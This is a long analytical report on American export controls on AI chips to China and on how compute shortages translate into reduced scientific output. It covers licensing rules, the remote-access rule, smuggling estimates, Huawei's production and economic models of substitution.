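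Much materials simulation still runs on ordinary processors, which the AI-chip thresholds are not designed to cover. A Chinese chemistry department can generally buy servers built on these processors without an American licence, unless the rules on supercomputers or listed organisations apply.

### The conditions for selling chips to China

The January 2026 policy added a higher pair of limits and allowed case-by-case review of some sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider an application if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 passes easily, the MI325X passes narrowly, and the B200 exceeds both limits. The effect on simulation is odd, because the MI325X, the best chip in the table for 64-bit work, became eligible for sale to China while the B300 remained under a presumption of denial.

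Several conditions protect American buyers. The seller must show that exports won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale there. If AMD had shipped 100,000 MI325X chips to American customers, for example, it could ship at most 50,000 to China and Macau. As American customers move on to newer chips, the allowance for older ones stops growing. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have an allowance of zero.

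An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips perform as stated in the licence application. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from outside the United States, and for Chinese companies' branches in most countries outside China. A company in Beijing could therefore have a better chance of getting a licence to ship chips to its head office than to its data centre in Malaysia.

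Finally, the seller has to vet the customer. Military users, weapons programmes and anyone on the Entity List may not receive the chips or use them remotely. If the customer rents out computing power, the seller must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places. The seller must also verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

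These terms suit a large company better than a shared research facility. A university computing centre may serve hundreds of groups whose members change every year, and it would have trouble naming them in advance if BIS treated it as a rental provider. The condition on weights is a bigger problem because materials scientists often publish the models they train so that others can check and reuse them. Read literally, the condition would require them to get permission first. BIS expected only about a hundred more applications a year, so it probably had bulk orders in mind rather than a laboratory that wants eight chips.

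### How American law follows a foreign-made chip

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS impose conditions on chips that never enter the United States if they are direct products of American technology, software or equipment. The rule applies to an AI chip if the chip is such a product, exceeds the performance thresholds and is going to a destination that the rule covers.

The second test used to exclude many countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then extended American jurisdiction over these chips worldwide, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS repealed most of that rule in November 2026 but, according to the National Law Review, kept the worldwide jurisdiction. A controlled chip also remains under American law when it is part of a foreign-made board or server.

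Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan to Nvidia's design, a Taiwanese firm installs it in a server, and a Malaysian company buys the server for its data centre. The chip is still subject to American rules, even though no American company has handled it since Nvidia sold it and the server may never have been in the United States. The Malaysian company may therefore need the American government's permission to change what it does with the server. This worldwide jurisdiction lets BIS add a licence requirement for a particular country or use whenever it wants, though not every sale needs a licence.

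### Chips that Chinese companies rent

BIS used that power in its remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, access to more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in Macau or the 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

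A group of 758 H100s exceeds the limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance), since 12 million divided by one H100's TPP is 757.96. National Law Review calculates that 574 MI325X chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would also exceed it. Because TPP is a rate, the rule limits how much computing capacity customers can use, but not how long they can use it.

For simulation, the same limit allows very different amounts of computing power depending on the chip. The largest permitted number of MI325X chips could do about 94,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 94 petaflops. The largest permitted number of H100s could do about 51 petaflops, and of B300s only about 0.3. BIS chose a limit that makes sense for AI training, and a Chinese company renting machines for fluid dynamics could get far more computing power within that limit by choosing the right chip. It could also rent ordinary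 processors, which don't count towards the 12 million.

According to WilmerHale, the limit applies to the total that all covered companies receive from a data centre. Ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would exceed it. A small Chinese drug-design firm could therefore lose its eight rented chips, or have to wait for a licence, because of other customers it knows nothing about. Dividing the capacity among several sites that share work over a network doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds up "linked data centers".

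Chip sellers must now check who uses the data centres they supply. According to the National Law Review, a seller has to obtain the data centre's own records of who its users are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule can apply even when the data centre's immediate customer is not Chinese, such as a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

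The only general exception is for commercial recommender systems. The system must only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The customer may not use the chips for anything else, and someone must file a report with BIS. WilmerHale points out that a system designed to generate new content doesn't qualify. Medicine, climate research and other sciences have no equivalent exception. BIS could still approve licences for them, because it reviews applications case by case, but according to Legal 500 it hasn't explained what it will consider.

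Data centres that already provide this much power to the covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. It is unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no reply. BIS may also lack the authority to regulate rented computing at all. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority, and that Congress hasn't passed it.

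BIS also claims that an older restriction already covered some of these arrangements. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence for controlled chips "for an entity" with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country. Most companies took this to mean chips that such an entity bought or received. BIS now interprets it to include chips in a data centre where the entity uses more than half of the computing power, and has invited companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. A Chinese customer that rents most of a small data centre could therefore create a licensing problem for its supplier even below 12 million TPP.

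The November rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company that can no longer rent a large cluster in Malaysia could still rent one in Virginia, although American officials could monitor it more easily there and other laws might apply. This is a strange result for a policy meant to limit China's computing power.

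### The five added countries

The November rule also requires a BIS licence for controlled chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. No licence is needed if the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the seller files monthly reports. Researchers outside China may notice this half of the rule sooner than the other.

A Brazilian university that wants one server with eight H100s will usually need a licence, while an American cloud company can install thousands of the same chips in São Paulo without one and rent them to the university. The new rule is stricter on this point than the AI Diffusion Rule it replaced, which would have let a customer in a country like Brazil buy 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Because applications are reviewed case by case, the university will probably get its chips eventually,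 but a three-year research grant leaves little time to wait for a licence.

### Whether a university is a company

The passages of the November rule that law firms quote apply to computing power supplied to "companies". Chinese universities and state research institutes are not companies in the ordinary sense. BIS used the broader word "entity" in its 2023 restriction, so one could argue that it deliberately left universities out of the November rule.

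Law firms' summaries do not settle whether the licence requirement covers universities as well as companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls the affected customers "entities" throughout, while Holland & Knight uses both "entities" and "companies" for the same requirement. None of the firms discusses universities. BIS also wants data centres to check whether "persons" in the listed countries, a still broader term, own or control a customer. It would be odd to restrict a Chinese battery company's access to 800 chips while allowing a military-linked university unlimited access.

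BIS may settle this open question after the comment period ends in January 2027. Three things are already fairly clear. The rule covers companies, including those owned by universities. A university that uses most of a data centre's computing power is an "entity" under the 2023 restriction as BIS now reads it. And a university in China needs a licence to import controlled chips, because that requirement depends on the destination. Only the status of institutions that rent a smaller share of a large data centre abroad is uncertain, and many operators will probably turn them away rather than take the risk.

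### Supercomputers

Scientists who run simulations face a separate restriction, which depends on the machine rather than the chip. It dates from the first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A supplier needs a licence for a wide range of processors, computers and components if it knows they will be used in a supercomputer in China or to build or maintain one. This includes ordinary processors that need no licence for an office server.

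The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume roughly equals the space in a 600-square-metre hall up to a height of two metres. BIS needed a volume limit because any large collection of computers, such as an online shop's servers, might otherwise qualify.

One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. A departmental cluster of 100 servers, each capable of 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second, would reach one petaflop, a hundredth of the limit. Most university chemistry and materials groups use clusters of about that size. The restriction affects national centres, which run the largest climate models, turbulence simulations and screening projects that calculate the properties of many thousands of materials.

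The supercomputer definition also affects AI clusters. About 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and fit easily within the definition's volume limit. The H20 is very slow at 64-bit arithmetic, but about 4,500 of them would reach 200 petaflops in 32-bit, so the government's worry about H20s in a Chinese supercomputer was consistent with its own definition. An order for 1,500 H200s would also amount to a supercomputer, but BIS could apparently approve it under the January 2026 policy, which BIS said applies when several review policies fit an application.

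### Listed universities and computing centres

BIS can restrict an institution more severely by putting it on the Entity List. In 2015 it listed China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin because it believed their machines supported work on nuclear explosives. It added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou in 2021. The list also includes several universities with military ties, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology.

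Suppliers usually need a licence to provide listed institutions with anything covered by American export law, regardless of the performance thresholds or the purpose of the research. After BIS listed two universities in Harbin in 2020, the American company MathWorks withdrew their access to MATLAB, a program that engineering students use for calculations and graphs. A listed supercomputing centre can't legally get an American replacement part without a licence, even for a machine used to study batteries.

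The list covers only the organisations it names, so it can miss companies they own. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions automatically to any organisation at least half owned by listed ones, which would have included many universities' companies. The government suspended this change that November after trade talks with China, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that the government has since prolonged the suspension. For now, a company owned by a listed university can still buy goods that the university can't, unless BIS also lists the company or the seller knows that the goods are for the university.

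### Foreign researchers and published work

American export law treats some disclosures of information within the United States as exports. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, defines these "deemed exports" as disclosures of controlled technology or source code to people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. They can happen at a conference, in a training session or on a laboratory tour. A professor in the United States who shows a Chinese doctoral student the unpublished details of a controlled chipmaking process may therefore need a licence.

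The restriction covers knowledge of how to make or develop controlled technology. Running a calculation on a controlled chip doesn't normally reveal that knowledge, so the same student can generally use the university's H100s to model a catalyst. The restriction therefore affects scientists who design chips or chipmaking materials much more than those who only use computers.

The controls do not cover most academic work. The regulations exclude information that is already public and the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community". An American group that develops a better method for predicting crystal structures can publish it, put the program online and work on it with colleagues in Shanghai, even at a listed university. The exclusion for fundamental research does not apply if the researchers never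 intended to publish or if they accept limits on publication, for example because a company funding the work wants the results kept secret.

The exclusion covers information and software but not equipment. Chinese materials scientists can read the American group's paper, download its program and use its trained weights if the group has released them. But the paper's openness doesn't help them get a cluster of H100s to retrain the model on their own data.

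## How much computing power the controls withhold

Chinese organisations get computing power from five sources: chips they bought legally before each ban, chips that American officials have licensed since, smuggled chips, machines they rent abroad, and chips designed in China. Outside analysts estimate how much each source supplies and add up the amounts in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

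ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. A follow-up with the same title estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need for the models they train and run, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, so the agreement is mildly reassuring, though the second writer conceded that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

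The controls withhold the difference between the computing power China has and what it would have had without them. Nobody can observe what it would have had, but licence applications give some idea.

### Legal purchases and licensed sales

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk estimates these purchases at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all in these five models.

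| Chip | When Chinese buyers could get it | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 2024 onwards | 32,500 | 21,500 |

About a seventh of this computing power came from chips bought before the first controls. Nearly all the rest came from chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to fit the rules, such as Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as its H100. The 2022 rule therefore withheld little computing power at first, and the large reduction in legal supply began only in October 2023.

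The unit understates how much the H20s added for running AI models and overstates how much they added for simulation. The 1.5 million H20s match about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, which matters for running models, but only about 22,000 in the 64-bit arithmetic used for simulation.

Licences issued since December 2025 could have nearly tripled China's legal stock. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the US approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs that companies asked to ship to China between December 2025 and May 2026. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for.

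The 2.5 million chips without approval nearly equal ChinaTalk's April estimate for the whole country. That figure is probably the best indication of how much the controls withhold, but it may be too high. Companies that expect a regulator to cut their orders have reason to ask for more than they need, and they may not have had the electricity or data centres to use all the chips.

Far fewer chips were delivered than approved. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Shipments then increased, and Business Today reports that Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China was $2.4 billion in the three months to October, after which the company halted all shipments. Assuming each chip sold for $25,000 to $35,000, that revenue represents about 70,000 to 95,000 chips, or around a tenth of the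 number approved.

Most of that shortfall doesn't come from American controls. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that China has in effect blocked H200 imports to make its companies buy domestic chips, and that a large number of H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. China also restricted the H20 in 2025 after the United States allowed its sale again. Since then, part of China's shortage has been its government's own choice.

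### Smuggled chips

Smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is more than China had bought legally, by ChinaTalk's count.

Epoch started with court cases and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived, so Epoch assumed that between half and all of the servers reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000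 at Megaspeed's sites. The investigation is unfinished, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. BIS can list a company without a conviction, so the listing doesn't confirm how many chips reached China.

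Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered smuggling. Suppose 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators and journalists discover 80 per cent of all smuggling, the true total is 250,000, but if they discover 10 per cent, it is 2 million. Epoch considered detection rates across that range and judged a rate of about 25 per cent most likely, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

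Epoch also made an estimate from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of sellers by the amount each sold, and got about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the cases. The Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were Nvidia's powerful Blackwell models.

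China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but such reasons seem unlikely to explain the whole $3.2 billion difference.

Very little of the documented smuggling supplied civilian science. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, enough to fill seven standard servers. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Procurement records miss purchases that institutions keep quiet, but 56 is still a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands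 of chips in the national estimates.

### Rented computing power

Rented computing power could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes these figures from Nikkei Asia. Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University, puts the share at a fifth now and perhaps a third next year, citing "credible estimates" without naming them.

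The two estimates are closer than they seem. The estimate of a quarter is a forecast for the end of the year, while the estimate of a fifth describes the present, and data centres in Southeast Asia were opening quickly. The share also depends heavily on how much other computing power is in the total. If China rents 1.2 million H100-equivalents, that is a quarter of 4.8 million or a fifth of 6 million, and nobody knows the total well enough to say which is right.

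ChinaTalk's estimates have changed much more than that. In April it put the rented share above a third, and its *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* still gave two-fifths in mid-November. About a week later, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model of China's supply and gave a fifth. The new model also has a much larger total, so the lower share doesn't mean China was renting less.

Rented chips matter more for training leading AI models than their one-fifth share suggests. ChinaTalk counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because companies can't easily train such models on scattered chips. It found that rented chips supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third of the computing power in those clusters. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled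 the overseas supply. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

The November 2026 rule could therefore withhold a lot of computing power, if BIS enforces it. ChinaTalk measures the effect in months of delay. If Chinese companies reach a level of computing power in June that they would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10 per cent of rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. The rule would have to stop roughly half of the rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

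Inspections should be easier because about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. The operator of the two largest gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs some of the world's biggest recommender systems, which the rule exempts. But if BIS accepts a broad reading of that exemption, or can't check what the chips are used for, much of the computing power in Johor could stay available.

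### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's current models, so together they would provide as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's own production would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch's range of uncertainty.

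Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still expected the computing power of Huawei's output to fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia is growing faster. Miller gives 4 per cent for 2027. David Feith, a former State Department official, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1 to 2 per cent of American production, which includes companies besides Nvidia.

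A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip production more than anything else. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, just before American controls on memory took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind, which suits some stages of running an AI model better than others. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has begun to produce the generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

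Epoch therefore also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it can produce nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should cut the memory advantage to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips should raise its advantage per gigabyte to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. Huawei would then make around a million H100-equivalents a year. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch expects Huawei to make only 12 to 18 million in 2030, well below Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

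The second limit is lithography. ASML can't sell its most advanced machines to China, so SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, uses an older type that has to print the finest patterns in several passes. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia is adopting. Huawei can compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to have defects. If 70 per cent of pieces measuring 137 square millimetres are free of defects, only about 12 per cent of pieces measuring 800 square millimetres will be, because each has nearly six times the area.

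Over the next year or two, Huawei may be able to make many more processors than it has memory for. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. If that forecast is right, controls on memory would withhold more computing power in the short run than controls on lithography, which limit how good each chip can be.

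Some Chinese companies also design their own chips and have them made abroad. The November rule ended an arrangement that let foundries approve these orders themselves, and TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to ChinaTalk.

DeepSeek may provide the first real test of whether Huawei's chips can train a leading model. Hindustan Times reports, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, though Singh describes this as a plan for 2027. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Success with V5 would prove that the chips and their software work at large scale, but not that China has enough of them. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents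 its chatbot will read to free more chips for training.

### How large the gap could become

Estimates of the compute gap differ partly because some count all the chips a country has and others count only those it gains in a year. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. If the US government allowed sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below four. Both figures measure one year's gain, while the total stock changes more slowly because it includes earlier purchases.

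ChinaTalk's November figures imply that China has a stock of about 6 million H100-equivalents, since 1.2 million is a fifth of the total. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, from October, put the American stock above 30 million, which would make it at least five times as large as China's. But the speakers in October thought the United States was at least ten times ahead. The present gap, from which forecasts for 2030 start, is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two.

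In December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group compared two possible American policies. It divided the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Under the transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, the government enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The strict policy doubles this ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. The last column of the table converts Rhodium's 2030 ratios into percentages.

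| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly | Chinese computing power in 2030 as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times | 20% or 33% |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times | 6% or 20% |

Strict enforcement would take away from China computing power equal to 13 or 14 per cent of the American total, and fast Chinese production would add about as much. If both happened, China would end up in 2030 where it would have been with a permissive American policy and slow production of its own.

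Whether strict controls are self-defeating because they drive China to make more chips depends partly on which years matter most. Suppose strict controls guarantee fast Chinese production and permissive ones guarantee slow production. On Rhodium's figures, the United States would lead by a factor of 5 in 2030 under either policy, but its lead in 2027 would be much larger under the strict one. Someone who expects AI to change everything by 2028 would therefore choose the strict policy. Someone who cares more about the 2030s might not, because it would leave China with a stronger chip industry and less need of American suppliers.

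Fast production also looks difficult. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so a fifth of the American stock in 2030 would probably be tens of millions. To reach that, Huawei would need help from other Chinese designers, or would have to do better on memory than Epoch assumes in its optimistic case. Rhodium thinks the United States will most likely muddle along between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes among Trump's advisers will keep it from committing to either.

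### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes the common criticism that the controls have promoted Chinese self-reliance instead of paralysing China's AI industry. Much of the drive for self-reliance began before the controls. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, came with a goal of meeting 70 per cent of the country's chip needs by 2025. Huawei introduced its first Ascend chips, and the software to program them, in 2018.

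The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020, which left SMIC as its only realistic manufacturer. The October 2022 rule can't have caused this, although a critic could fairly count the earlier measures as part of the same policy.

The clearest change after 2022 was that China's large technology companies wanted more Chinese AI chips. Alibaba expects to train its models increasingly on chips from its own subsidiary, and Tencent plans to spend much more on Chinese chips. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, according to a brokerage estimate in Hindustan Times. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of the market in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. The government has also spent more. Its third chip fund, in 2024, was about as large as the first two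 combined.

Market share overstates the progress, however. If Chinese buyers take 100 chips a year and 20 are Chinese, the domestic share is 20 per cent. If a ban then removes 60 of the foreign chips, the share rises to 50 per cent even though Chinese firms make no more chips than before. Production has also grown, and Huawei's nearly doubled in 2026, but Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 contained TSMC processors and South Korean memory that it had obtained despite the controls.

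More customers may help Huawei most with its software. Programmers find Huawei's tools much harder to use than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia improved its own tools by working with demanding AI companies that exposed their faults. Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips now have a reason to help Huawei in the same way. This is probably the most convincing case of controls helping a Chinese competitor, though Epoch still puts Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's.

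The controls have also held back manufacturing. In 2020 TSMC was making Huawei's phone processors on a 5-nanometre process, but in 2026 SMIC's best process in mass production is still 7-nanometre. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have kept ordering from TSMC, so it would have better chips and SMIC would have fewer advanced chips to make. The controls seem to have moved chipmaking into China sooner but reduced the computing power of Chinese-designed chips.

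The Chinese government restricted the H20 and then the H200 when the United States was willing to sell them, which also weakens the claim that American denial drives the policy. If the government became cautious because of years of controls, part of the controls' effect is permanent, even with new sales.

Chinese factories have also grown because the controls left out many of the machines they need. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of that type. Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that at this rate China could approach or match American AI chip production within a decade. The Match Act would restrict both the machines and their servicing, so the roughly 180 that China imported in those two years would become harder to maintain.

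## How computing power turns into scientific results

A country that loses nine-tenths of its computing power loses less than nine-tenths of its scientific output, because each additional chip helps a researcher less than the one before, and research also takes ideas, data, instruments and time. How much a shortage harms a field therefore depends on how fast the benefit of extra chips declines and on whether anything else can replace the missing calculations.

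### What ten times the computing power buys

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares computing power with results in five activities, using records that go back to the 1950s for chess and weather. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in results that computing power alone accounts for.

| Activity | Measure of results | Gain from ten times the compute | Share of variation |
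|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Programs' Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in American temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% (73% at seven days) |
| Protein structure | Match between predicted and real shape, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% |

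In all five, steady improvement took an exponential increase in computing power. A weather agency that goes from 1 unit of compute to 10 reduces its three-day error by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. To reduce it by another third of a degree, the agency has to go from 10 units to 100, adding ten times as much compute as it did the first time.

Research often needs a lot of computing power because the number of calculations multiplies quickly. If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, a program must examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length of each side produces eight times as many boxes. Forecasters also run the model 50 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the outcomes diverge.

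The same arithmetic also suggests that a shortage does less damage. The computing power of the American weather agency, NOAA, grew by about 51 per cent a year, so each tenfold increase took five to six years. On these figures, an agency that lost nine-tenths of its computing power would be set back five or six years in computing, but the error in its three-day forecasts would grow by only a third of a degree.

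Some of these results are much firmer than others. The protein figure comes from five models, because hardly any research groups in that field reported how much compute they used. The oil figure comes from one company, because the data from three others were too thin or unreliable to use. The oil figure also can't hold over a wide range of compute, since two tenfold increases in compute would add 86 percentage points to a success rate that can't exceed 100.

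Computing power and results both rose for decades, so they would look closely related even if neither affected the other. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers test the connection directly. Before a weather agency buys a faster machine, for example, it can run the current one for twice as long and check whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't establish how much of the past improvement came from it, because programmers were improving their methods in the same years. In chess, computing power accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in results. Yet according to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer could have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, who actually lost to a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Better methods must have contributed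 far more than the remaining 12 per cent suggests.

### Replacing the missing chips

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into a result. Suppose research output Y depends on compute C and on everything else, L, which includes people, laboratories and data. One common form is

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight of compute in research, between 0 and 1. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). When s is well below 1, compute and everything else are complements, like a car and its fuel, so a shortage of either limits research output. When s is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for less of the other. When s = 1, the formula becomes Y = C^a × L^(1−a).

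Suppose C and L both start at 1, a is 0.3, and compute then falls to a tenth while everything else stays the same.

- If s = 0.5, then r = −1, and the bracket is 0.3/0.1 + 0.7 = 3.7. Output is 1/3.7, or 27 per cent of what it was.
- If s = 1, output is 0.1 to the power 0.3, or 50 per cent.
- If s = 2, then r = 0.5, and the bracket is 0.3 × √0.1 + 0.7 = 0.795. Output is the square of that, or 63 per cent.

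The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of compute.

| Compute compared with before | Output if s = 0.5 | Output if s = 1 | Output if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 77% | 81% | 83% |
| A tenth | 27% | 50% | 63% |
| Ten times | 137% | 200% | 272% |

The value of s makes little difference when a country loses half its compute, but a great deal after a deep cut, because by then researchers have used up the easy replacements. The table also shows that if compute is hard to replace, a deep cut badly hurts a rival's research, but a country that also buys ten times as many chips for itself raises its own output by only 37 per cent, because its people and laboratories can't keep up.

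The case s = 0.5 describes a project whose steps happen in sequence and can't replace one another. With a tenth of the compute, the three months of computation in the earlier ten-month project become thirty, and the whole project takes 37 months. It runs at 27 per cent of its old speed, which matches the formula. Most researchers would find a better option than waiting thirty months, so the true s is probably higher for many projects.

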